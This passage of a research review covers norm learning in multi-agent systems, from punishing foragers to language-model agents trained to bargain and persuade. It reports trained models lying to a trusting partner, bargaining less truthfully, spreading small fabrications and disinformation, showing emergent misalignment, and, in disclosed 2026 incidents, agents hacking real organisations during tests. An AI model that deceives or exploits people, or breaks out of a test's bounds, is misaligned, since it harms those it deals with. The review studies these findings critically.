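In the best games, it became clear early on who would go first. One player usually kept a steady speed while the other accelerated and crossed. The player with the better starting position or speed tended to go first. When neither had that advantage, the vehicle went first more often, so the player with more to lose from a collision gave way more often. This makes crossing easier to coordinate, but it isn't fair in the sense of equal outcomes or taking turns.

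The researchers identified three features of successful games: a predictable outcome, one player claiming priority while the other yields, and attention to who has the advantage. The last was especially important when copies of one policy played each other. Policies that ignored who had the advantage scored lower, because nothing led one copy to go and the other to wait. The Tartu agents had solved this problem without using the stop lines.

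Yang and colleagues then trained two agents by reinforcement learning. The first agent was rewarded for its own score and progress, with a small penalty for estimated collision risk. The second agent's reward added terms for the three features and for both players' combined score. Both agents started from a network that imitated human players and trained against a varied pool of frozen policies. The experiment therefore tests what an agent learns from a task reward when its partners don't learn, rather than what it learns in self-play.

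The estimated probability of a collision stayed at around 0.15 for the first agent and fell to about 0.05 for the second. In a tournament among ten policies, the first agent's own score was fairly high but its combined score was notably lower, so much of its success came at its partners' expense. When it drove against an aggressive opponent, both players scored close to zero. An agent that had learned to exploit only tolerant partners would have given way to this opponent. The first agent seems to have been pushy with everyone, which gained it points when the partner yielded but hurt its score when the partner didn't.

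The researchers conclude that optimizing a task reward doesn't produce human-like coordination. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two agents' rewards differed in more than the social terms. The collision-risk weight was 0.015 for the first agent and 0.030 for the second, and the second also earned less for progress. Some of the second agent's restraint may therefore have come from its stronger collision penalty. Training a third agent with the second agent's weights but without the social terms would show how much those terms contributed.

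## Foraging agents that punish one another

In the racing and driving experiments, the simulator deducted points from agents that behaved badly, and in the repeated games, the victim could retaliate. Human norms also rely on punishment by people who weren't harmed themselves, such as a driver who honks at someone for cutting off a third car. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied whether simulated foragers could learn this kind of punishment and whether it would make a group better off.

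### The poisonous berry

Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, move around a small two-dimensional world and eat berries of 24 colours. Each agent learns with its own network. Berries of every colour earn 4 points, and there are enough that the agents don't compete for them. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 time steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each berry earns it only 1 point.

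The delay makes the poison hard to identify. An agent that eats a berry every five steps will have eaten 20 more after the poisonous one before its rewards fall, and the learning algorithm has to determine which berry caused the drop. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem.

The agents can also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. Normally the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

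- With no taboo, shooting never earns anything.
- With a useful taboo, an agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see this mark itself. An agent that shoots a marked agent receives the 35 points its target loses, which leaves it 15 points ahead after the cost of shooting. The hit removes the mark.
- With a useful taboo and a pointless one, eating a certain harmless berry also leaves a mark. Köster and colleagues call this a "silly rule" and compare it to rules about clothing or hairstyles.

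An agent that hasn't learned about the poison has no way to tell the two taboos apart.

Even a well-aimed punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, since the target loses 35 and the shooter gains 15. A taboo therefore benefits the group only if it prevents enough poisoning to make up for the points lost to punishment.

The useful taboo helped agents learn to avoid the poison, which agents in the five populations without a taboo never did. In the 15 populations with the useful taboo and the 15 with both taboos, agents spent less and less time poisoned. After the initial learning, they also earned more in total than agents without a taboo, even after losses from punishment.

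Adding the pointless taboo raised rewards further, but only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The advantage in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

### Why a pointless taboo helped

The agents learned in a fixed order. They first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and finally began eating fewer forbidden berries.

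The agents had to start punishing reliably before training gave them much incentive to avoid forbidden berries. Eating a harmless forbidden berry gains 4 points and loses 35q on average, where q is the probability that others punish the offender, so eating it raises an agent's expected score as long as q is below about 11%.

Learning to punish is difficult too. An untrained agent fires more or less at random. If a fraction m of its targets are marked, an average shot earns

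15m − 20(1 − m) = 35m − 20

which is negative unless more than four sevenths of the targets are marked. An agent may therefore give up shooting before it has learned to tell marked agents from unmarked ones. With two forbidden berries instead of one, more agents carry marks early in training. Random shots then lose less on average, and more of them hit a marked agent.

Köster and colleagues give the related explanation that practice with one taboo improves enforcement of the other, because chasing an offender and aiming at it take the same skills whichever berry it ate. Learning to avoid one forbidden berry doesn't help an agent avoid the other, because it has to learn to recognise each one separately. Late in training, the populations with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than those with one, although twice as many were growing.

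Differences between populations partly support this account. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.39) and could be due to chance. If practice is the explanation, other ways of producing more early offenders, such as making the poisonous berry more common, should also work.

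The term "silly rules" comes from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018). The paper describes the Awá of Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Neither practice seems to make the arrows work better. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers and much longer arrows, and he doesn't socialise with the village. Somewhat similarly, overbearing young animals may lose their play partners.

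Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different benefit of such rules, which involves information instead of practice. The agents in their model already know the rules, but they don't know how many members of their group will punish a violation. Learning this through important rules is risky, because a victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 point otherwise. Agents can learn the same thing through a pointless rule with nothing at stake for the victim.

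In the simulations, 100-member groups with many silly rules that took little effort to follow were less likely to collapse when members wrongly came to believe that punishers were scarce. These groups also broke up faster when punishers really had become too few for membership to be worthwhile.

The rules have to use up few points because punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signaling that they will punish. If 95% of interactions involve silly rules, a punisher signals 20 times for each important interaction. At 0.02 points per signal, the total is 0.4 points, a large part of the 1 point at stake, and simulated groups with a high share of silly rules collapsed quickly. At 0.0005 points per signal, the total is only 0.01.

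### Alone with a forbidden berry

To find out what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues put each one in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or one other agent. The agents did not learn during these tests, which lasted at most 30 steps. Agents that had trained with both taboos tended to leave the harmless forbidden berry alone, although no other agent was there to punish them for eating it.

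This resembles the test of offering an unpunished gain. The result is consistent with a learned norm, but the agents' training provides a simpler explanation. A marked agent stayed marked until another agent punished it, and an agent could see less than half the length of its world. An agent that ate a forbidden berry with nobody in view could therefore still meet a punisher soon afterwards.

A better test would let marks fade quickly in one walled-off part of the world during training. Agents that were only avoiding punishment should learn to eat the forbidden berry there and nowhere else.

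In the same tests, agents trained with both taboos shot a marked agent sooner than agents trained with one. They were punishing an offence that hadn't harmed them, but each hit had earned them 15 points in training, nearly as much as four berries, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they had learned a norm. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the agents a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would arise without it. They suggest that groups might motivate punishment by punishing members who fail to punish, but they did not simulate this.

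The agents also learned some restraint in using the beam. They stopped shooting agents that had done nothing wrong, which was easy to learn because shooting an unmarked agent lost the shooter 20 points and gained it nothing. Populations without a taboo, where no shot could earn points, learned this fastest.

### Learning what the group punishes

In the berry experiment, the program decides which berries are forbidden. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues had agents use one another's behaviour to learn what was forbidden.

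Each agent in this experiment has a classifier, a network that learns to predict whether the group would punish the behaviour in a given scene. Its training examples are moments when one agent had another within range of its beam. An example counts as disapproval if the first agent fired and as approval if it did not. The examples come from the whole group, including encounters the learning agent never saw.

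The designers then added a motive to punish as the group does. An agent receives

- +α if it fires and its classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more
- −β if it fires and the classifier puts the chance below 50%
- 0 if it doesn't fire.

In the main experiments, β was twice as large as α, so an agent lost twice as much for punishing against the group's pattern as it gained for punishing in line with it. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from it and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

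Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games where a group does well only if enough members work towards the same goal. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. A colour grows faster when more of it is planted, so everyone benefits if the group settles on one. Half the agents get twice as many points from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as many from green.

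The second game is a version of Hughes and colleagues' *Cleanup* in which the river contains two kinds of pollution, and no apples grow if the group removes both equally. In both games an agent's colour changes to match its latest work, or to grey when it eats, so the others can usually recognise a free rider.

Groups with the classifier and the added motive coordinated better than groups of ordinary learning agents. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, they planted an average of more than half of the patches in a single colour. They also earned more in both games, even counting their losses from being shot.

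However, the number of shots stayed about the same in *Allelopathic Harvest* and increased in the river game. Ordinary agents also shot one another, partly to compete for food. The gains therefore came from a change in how the agents used the beam.

The designers also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When it kept learning in the river game, the group's rewards rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once everyone stops breaking a rule, the classifier gets no more examples of punishment for breaking it. It may then forget the rule, and the old behaviour can return.

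The two experiments differ in how much the agents had to learn for themselves:

| | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Supplied | Learned from the group's punishments |
| Which acts count as punishment | Supplied | Supplied |
| A visible sign of what an agent has done | Supplied | Supplied |
| The motive to punish | Supplied: 15 points per marked target | Supplied: points for punishing as the group does |
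| How to punish and how to avoid punishment | Learned | Learned |

Vinitsky and colleagues come closer to showing agents learning a norm, because the group set the standard. But the agents still punished one another because their designers rewarded them for it, and the experiment did not test whether they would keep to the standard if punishment stopped.

### How bad norms take hold

The classifier learns whatever pattern of punishment exists early in training, and the added motive then strengthens that pattern. Some groups in *Allelopathic Harvest* therefore settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If a blue berry is worth 1 point to everyone, a red one is worth 2 points to half the group and 1 point to the other half. Switching from blue to red would benefit half the agents and leave the rest no worse off per berry. But an agent that began replanting alone might lose points to punishment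 and have little effect on which colour dominated.

Blue is the fairest of the three colours if fairness means equal outcomes, since every agent gets the same reward from each blue berry. But equality is a poor measure of a norm here, because it results from no agent getting the colour it likes.

Vinitsky and colleagues write that in some games their agents might adopt only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that enforcing any norm takes effort that may not be worthwhile.

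The classifier counts every shot as disapproval, but agents also shoot to drive competitors away from food. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest pattern may be as simple as shooting whoever might compete for a visible berry. A classifier trained on such shots would learn that approaching a berry near another agent is forbidden. The added motive would then reward every agent for punishing that approach, which would turn competitive aggression into a harmful norm.

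An agent that enforced this norm might do well on the test of whether it punishes violators as a bystander. That test can show that an agent supports its group's standard, but not that the standard limits force or is fair.

### Sanctions and penalties

Leibo and colleagues object to treating punishment in this way. This is partly a criticism of their own earlier work, since Leibo and Köster co-authored both foraging studies. In the group's 2026 theory, a sanction is social information that makes the disapproved behaviour less likely in anyone who sees or hears about the sanction, whether or not it harms the offender. Someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately doesn't punish the prime minister, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

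A steward who announces a penalty informs every driver who hears the decision, including those who have never committed the offence. But a penalty term, such as the one for collisions in Gran Turismo Sophy's training, reaches only the algorithm training the agent.

The other problem with reward-based models, according to the theory, is that they depend heavily on numbers that researchers have to choose. In the berry experiment, for example, a shooter loses 20 points and gains 35 for hitting a marked agent. If it gained only 15, it would lose 5 points on every hit, so the agents would have no reason to punish anyone and neither taboo would be enforced. The forgiveness thresholds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also depend on the payoffs.

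Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but argue that one can explain these effects without a built-in reward, by modelling people as something like language models that predict what someone like them does in a given situation. Two human studies bear on whether punishment also conveys information. *Punish and Voice* compares punishments, messages and sanctions in a game about contributing to a common fund, and reports that punishment raises cooperation when combined with a signal about the norm. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* found that people also learn how to punish by watching others.

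Agents trained by reward can also learn from sanctions. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment, each agent's classifier learned from punishments that the agent neither gave nor received. When the researchers limited each classifier to sanctions its agent had observed directly, the agents still did better than ordinary ones, but not as well as agents that learned from the whole group's sanctions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulated agents also revised their beliefs after seeing whether a bystander was a punisher, even when the rule at issue was pointless.

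The foragers in the berry experiment had less use for such information because the same berry was forbidden in every episode, so an agent could learn the rule once from its own punishments. If the forbidden berry changed from one group to the next, an agent could avoid being shot by noticing which offenders the others were shooting. Foragers might learn to watch for sanctions under those conditions, since Weis and colleagues' agents learned to work out whom they were facing when their partners varied.

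This reply answers only part of the objection. The designers had to tell the classifier which acts were sanctions, whereas people learn from their culture that a frown or a gesture expresses disapproval. Reward-trained agents can learn from sanctions what a group disapproves of, but in these experiments the designers still had to build the motive to punish into the reward.

Researchers can directly test the difference between a sanction and a penalty by having an agent that has never broken a rule watch others get punished for breaking it. If the agent then avoids that behaviour, it has used the sanction as information.

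### NormGym: a newcomer with unfamiliar rules

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test language models in this situation. The model controls a newcomer in a small simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, with five to nine other agents that follow fixed programs. The newcomer has two goals, for example to order at the counter and then leave. Nothing physically stops it from breaking the local norm while completing both. An agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross, which everyone can see for one time step.

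The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't rely on customs it already knows. They fall into four families:

- *Access* norms (12) restrict where an agent may go, for example which door it may leave by.
- *Procedure* norms (11) restrict how or when it may act, for example by requiring a pause between moves.
- *Coordination* norms (16) require agents to queue in a particular shape, such as a zigzag.
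- *Allocation* norms (11) govern shared resources, for example the order in which agents may take seats.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm by acting, watching and updating a written belief about it. At least one of the other agents breaks the norm during this period. Li and colleagues then test the newcomer with its final belief fixed. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm always fails. A test counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both goals without breaking the norm.

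| Joint success in the familiar layout | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |

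The four smaller language models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so its failures came mostly from breaking the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol's result when told the norm suggests that its main difficulty was discovering the norm. Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar layouts (51.3%), which means much of what it had learned applied beyond a single floor plan.

The human figure overstates how well a typical person does, because Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm got about four attempts. If every attempt were an independent success or failure, people who succeeded 41% of the time would reach 88% by this measure. The figure shows that the tasks are solvable, which is mainly what Li and colleagues intended, but it doesn't show that a typical person outperforms Opus 5.

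In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol could distinguish norms from mere conventions. They took eight norms that the model had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an additional habit that nobody punished. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm.

The models learned much less from sanctions against others than from sanctions against themselves. Their beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep away from members of other social groups. It watched 173 moves that contradicted this belief go unpunished, and changed its mind only after one of its own moves was sanctioned. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others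 or on a mix of that and their own experience.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions. Their theory uses language models as a stand-in for human minds, so it is a problem for the conjecture that such models made poor use of the sanctions they observed in NormGym. However, the test is narrow because the theory concerns people who share a culture and a language, while NormGym uses red crosses on a grid and norms chosen to be unfamiliar.

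Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some norms and tested it on other norms from the same family. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% when it was trained both to choose permissible actions and to judge the actions of others, but stayed at 0% when it was trained only to judge. Even the trained models almost never revised their beliefs after watching other agents.

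Li and colleagues also trained simple reinforcement-learning agents from scratch, a separate one for each norm. One type reached 100% of its goals when it lost no points for violations or collisions. With those penalties, it reached 10.7% of its goals and achieved joint success in 8% of tests. An agent can respond to a penalty by failing to do its task, as the early version of Gran Turismo Sophy did when it pulled over to let everyone pass.

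NormGym measures whether an agent can discover a norm and keep to it when violations bring a red cross. To find out whether an agent would comply without that threat, researchers could tell it the norm and that nobody will sanction violations, then see whether it takes the shorter route.

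## Language-model agents trained against one another

In NormGym, most of the language models were finished products placed among fixed programs. Other researchers train language models further by having them bargain, compete for customers or share resources. The contact consists of messages and offers, and the harm is lost points or money. Unlike a simulated wrestler, a language model doesn't start from random behaviour, because it has learned from human writing. Its developers have often also trained it to be helpful, so it may already cooperate. These experiments test whether the model keeps any restraint it already has when it is rewarded for its own success.

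Prompting alone can also change how a model treats others. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts and then rewrote their own instructions based on the result. When the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after the rewrite, and it made more false claims. Unlike the experiments below, this one did not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so deleting the new instructions would restore the original model.

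### Sharing coins with a copy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues found that training language models on repeated games made them greedy. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so the models couldn't simply recall advice about it. In another, Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls without exchanging messages.

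The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other player values each coin at 1. They exchange messages and then each ask for up to ten coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The players then see each other's hands and requests, so they can retaliate in later rounds.

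If the players always give all ten coins to the winning hand, they earn 100 points a round between them, or an average of 50 each over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to the winning hand and 5 to the losing hand, for an average of 27.5. A player with the losing hand can gain 5 points by asking for all ten coins, but this takes 50 points from a partner who also asked for ten.

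Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own points and had it play against the current version of itself. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's average score started above what mutual defection yields and fell to that level during training.

In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents still told each other the truth about their hands, then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partners asked for ten coins whatever they were told.

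The agents did learn to mislead a more trusting partner. The researchers trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights were frozen and which was set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at its partner's expense. Sometimes it held scissors against rock, claimed that scissors beat rock, and told GPT-OSS-120B to ask for less. The larger model went along with it. Because its weights were frozen, training could not teach it to stop believing such claims.

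The small model exploited its partner's tolerance. This held on average over three training runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano, also set to reason briefly, showed a similar pattern. More careful reasoning by the larger models might have prevented the exploitation.

### Building reciprocity into the learning rule

To prevent greed, Piche and colleagues adapted a form of opponent shaping that *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had introduced for smaller networks. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an agent's actions in proportion to its own advantage. Advantage Alignment instead uses, for agent 1 at step t,

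A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, the sum runs over earlier steps k, γ discounts older steps, and β sets the strength of the added term.

If agent 1 has done well recently, the sum is positive and training also reinforces actions that benefit agent 2. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. The designers therefore built reciprocity into the algorithm, while each agent's reward remained its own score. The method needs the partner's advantages during training but not afterwards.

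The researchers tested the trained agents with several partners. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy partners were agents trained to maximize their own points, and the cooperative partners were agents trained to maximize the two players' combined points.

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent, points per round | Partner, points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
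| Advantage Alignment with its own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little to greedy partners but earned more than the cooperators they met, which Piche and colleagues describe as partial exploitation. But they also report that two of their eight training runs turned greedy, and the averages include those runs. The two failed runs could account for all the exploitation. If both failures affected this game and those agents treated cooperators as other greedy agents did, the remaining six would have averaged about 43.0 points to the cooperators' 43.6.

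In Split No-Comm, the agents scored 134 points to the cooperators' 102.7. The same calculation, leaving out two greedy runs, would narrow the gap only to about 131 against 114. Some of the agents that had learned to reciprocate still took advantage of partners that never retaliated.

Piche and colleagues also froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new ones against them. Like the small model facing GPT-OSS-120B, the new agents were rewarded for their own points, but they learned to cooperate. The same kind of training for selfish reward taught agents to mislead a partner that tolerated it and to cooperate with one that retaliated, which is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the partner affects what an agent learns.

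Practising against older copies did not produce cooperation by itself. When the researchers set β to zero but kept earlier versions as opponents, every run became greedy. Older copies of an agent that is becoming greedy may be too similar to one another. Weis and colleagues instead trained small networks with a mixed pool of partners. They expect their approach to extend to large models, which can also adapt to a partner during an interaction, but they did not train any.

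The method is also fragile. With the settings used for Qwen, three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Instructions to reciprocate produced something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma without further training, but did not produce reliable cooperation in the other two games.

### Bargaining over a price

In a repeated game, a partner can retaliate. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) removed that opportunity in *Used Car Salesbots?* by making each sale a separate encounter. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2. Any price in between benefits both, and the $1 difference between their limits is the surplus. In each round, both agents send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

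The researchers used two learning algorithms to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, as either buyer or seller against a frozen copy of the original. The trained agent's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The researchers gave it more information than its partner by showing it both sides' limits.

With a surplus of $1, a trained buyer paid about 45 cents less than an untrained one. A trained seller got 35 cents more with one algorithm and 47 cents more with the other. With the second algorithm, the average price was above the most the buyer was supposed to pay. The frozen buyer knew its limit and could have refused, but it bought at a loss, so the learner again gained from a partner that failed to protect itself.

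A separate model, GPT-5.2, rated how truthful the agents were about their own limits in the conversations. On its scale, 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant full helpfulness even against the agent's own interest. Training reduced the buyer's rating by 0.35 and the seller's by as much as 0.72, although the reward did not directly encourage deception.

The ratings, unlike the price changes, depend on the judge, and they may overstate how much the agents' language changed. In one example, the original model and a jointly trained version wrote nearly identical, friendly messages, but the trained version made offers beyond its partner's limit. The judge saw the offers and both sides' true limits, so the tougher offers may have led it to rate similar wording less favorably. Rating messages with the prices removed would help separate the effect of the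 wording from that of the offers.

Training one model to play both roles also failed to produce an even split. The price shifted in the seller's favour in most conditions, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and total gains fell by as much as 14% of the surplus. When the jointly trained model bargained with the original, it raised the price by 9–27% of the surplus as a seller and lowered the price by at most 12% as a buyer, so its tougher selling carried over to a partner it had not trained with.

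Tougher bargaining can be self-protection rather than exploitation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made small language models reject offers more actively and use more phrases such as "final offer". The share of messages with such phrases rose from 1% to 11% in one bargaining task, from 3% to 23% in another, and from 2% to 43% in a third. The messages generally stayed courteous. A negotiator that can refuse a bad deal is harder to exploit than one like the buyer that paid more than its limit. Swapping in partners that give in easily would show whether the trained models also take advantage of them.

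### Competing for an audience

A seller may also exploit someone who never bargains with it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. A model received a real product description, candidate biography or news article and wrote two competing messages about it. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different life stories, who chose between the two messages, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the winning one. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

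This method, rejection fine-tuning, has no numerical penalty or reward but reinforces whatever the majority prefers. The models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table shows the share of messages flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
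|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social-media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of these ten comparisons show an increase. El and Zou emphasise the relative changes, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, but most of the rates started low. For Qwen's sales pitches, a rise of about 40% means roughly 13 misleading pitches instead of 9. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from ordinary rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. With text feedback alone, Llama's sales gain was 5.9 percentage points over an even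 split.

The most troubling examples are small fabrications. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. Another model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

The simulated audience saw the competing messages but not the original descriptions or articles, so it could reward an attractive claim without knowing whether it was true. El and Zou suggest that real people might draw on outside knowledge to penalize fabrications. Giving half the simulated customers the product description would test this. If misrepresentation rose only when the audience could not check the claims, the models would be learning to exploit its ignorance.

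El and Zou also trained models on a second kind of audience, described by demographic traits such as age and income instead of life stories. Sales misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The effect of competition on honesty therefore depends on the audience, though the increases in sales misrepresentation and populism are more consistent.

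Human readers preferred a trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasion carried over from simulated customers to people. The test doesn't show that false claims caused the preference, because the trained model's descriptions may also have been better written.

### Skills learned in zero-sum games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on games in which bluffing or outmanoeuvring an opponent is legitimate: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, receiving 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Scoring the negotiation this way makes it zero-sum, so a deal that leaves both sides better off earns no more than any other draw.

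The training improved abilities outside these games. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, across the three training games and three unfamiliar ones, rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. Much of the increase in win rate could reflect the base model learning to follow instructions and play properly, since an instruction-trained model without the game practice averaged 57.6%.

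When the researchers instead trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its other abilities improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues say the model had learned to exploit the opponent's fixed strategy. But exploiting predictable moves is ordinary good play in a zero-sum game, and it differs from taking advantage of a trusting partner's restraint.

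The unfamiliar games included one called Truth and Deception, in which the model's win rate rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. This gain doesn't show that the model became less honest elsewhere. Like the test in which the sumo wrestler kept its balance in the wind, these games measure whether skill transfers. To test whether conduct also transfers, researchers could give the trained models a cooperative task in which lying would help them and see whether they lie more than they did before training.

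### When bad conduct spreads, and what permission changes

Training a language model to misbehave in a narrow task can affect its behaviour elsewhere. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on narrow sets of unsafe examples and found harmful or deceptive behaviour in unrelated situations, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Those models learned from examples, whereas Piche and colleagues' agents discovered for themselves that misleading a partner benefited them, so exploitation learned in a bargaining game may not spread in the same way.

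One proposed remedy is to request the bad behaviour explicitly during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on examples of insecure code with instructions that called them malicious and evil. When tested without those instructions, the models rarely showed misconduct beyond insecure code. The idea is that the instructions already ask for the behaviour in the examples, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its default behaviour.

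A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a mathematical sketch of this explanation. If training rewards a certain level of a bad trait, and an instruction already brings the model close to that level, training has little left to change. The paper accordingly finds that instructions that elicit more of the misbehaviour before training tend to leave less of it afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many instructions with little compute before training.

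The models still learned the behaviour. In the insecure-code study, telling a model "You are evil" easily brought back the wider misconduct. Telling it "You write insecure code" brought some of it back, and so, surprisingly, did an instruction to write secure code. The training had tied the misconduct to certain contexts, but imprecisely. An agent that behaves well under ordinary instructions could still misbehave when something in a new task resembles its training.

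These instructions also went beyond permission, because telling a model that it is evil differs from telling it that a normally forbidden move is allowed in this game. The bargaining experiments would be a good place to compare the two. Researchers could train one seller with no comment on deception, another with a statement that bluffing is part of the exercise, and a third with an instruction to deceive. They could then compare how honest the three are in an ordinary sales task.

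Animals also mark some rough behaviour as belonging to a special context. A dog often bows before playing, with its forelegs down and its rump in the air, and its partner can take the chasing and biting that follow as play. A prompt that permits cheating in training similarly separates the cheating from ordinary conduct. However, the prompt goes to the model being trained and its partner may never see it, whereas a dog's partner sees the bow and can join in or walk away. Playing dogs also limit how hard they bite, while a model trained on insecure code under such a prompt practises the harmful behaviour in full.

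In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. The incidents show that a test intended to be harmless can have real victims if its boundaries fail, but not what kind of training caused the agents' conduct. The tests called for hacking, faults in the test setup contributed to at least some of the incidents, and the models had been through many kinds of training beforehand. To find out whether training agents against one another causes such conduct, for example, researchers would need to train otherwise similar models with and without that competition and put both through the same properly contained test.
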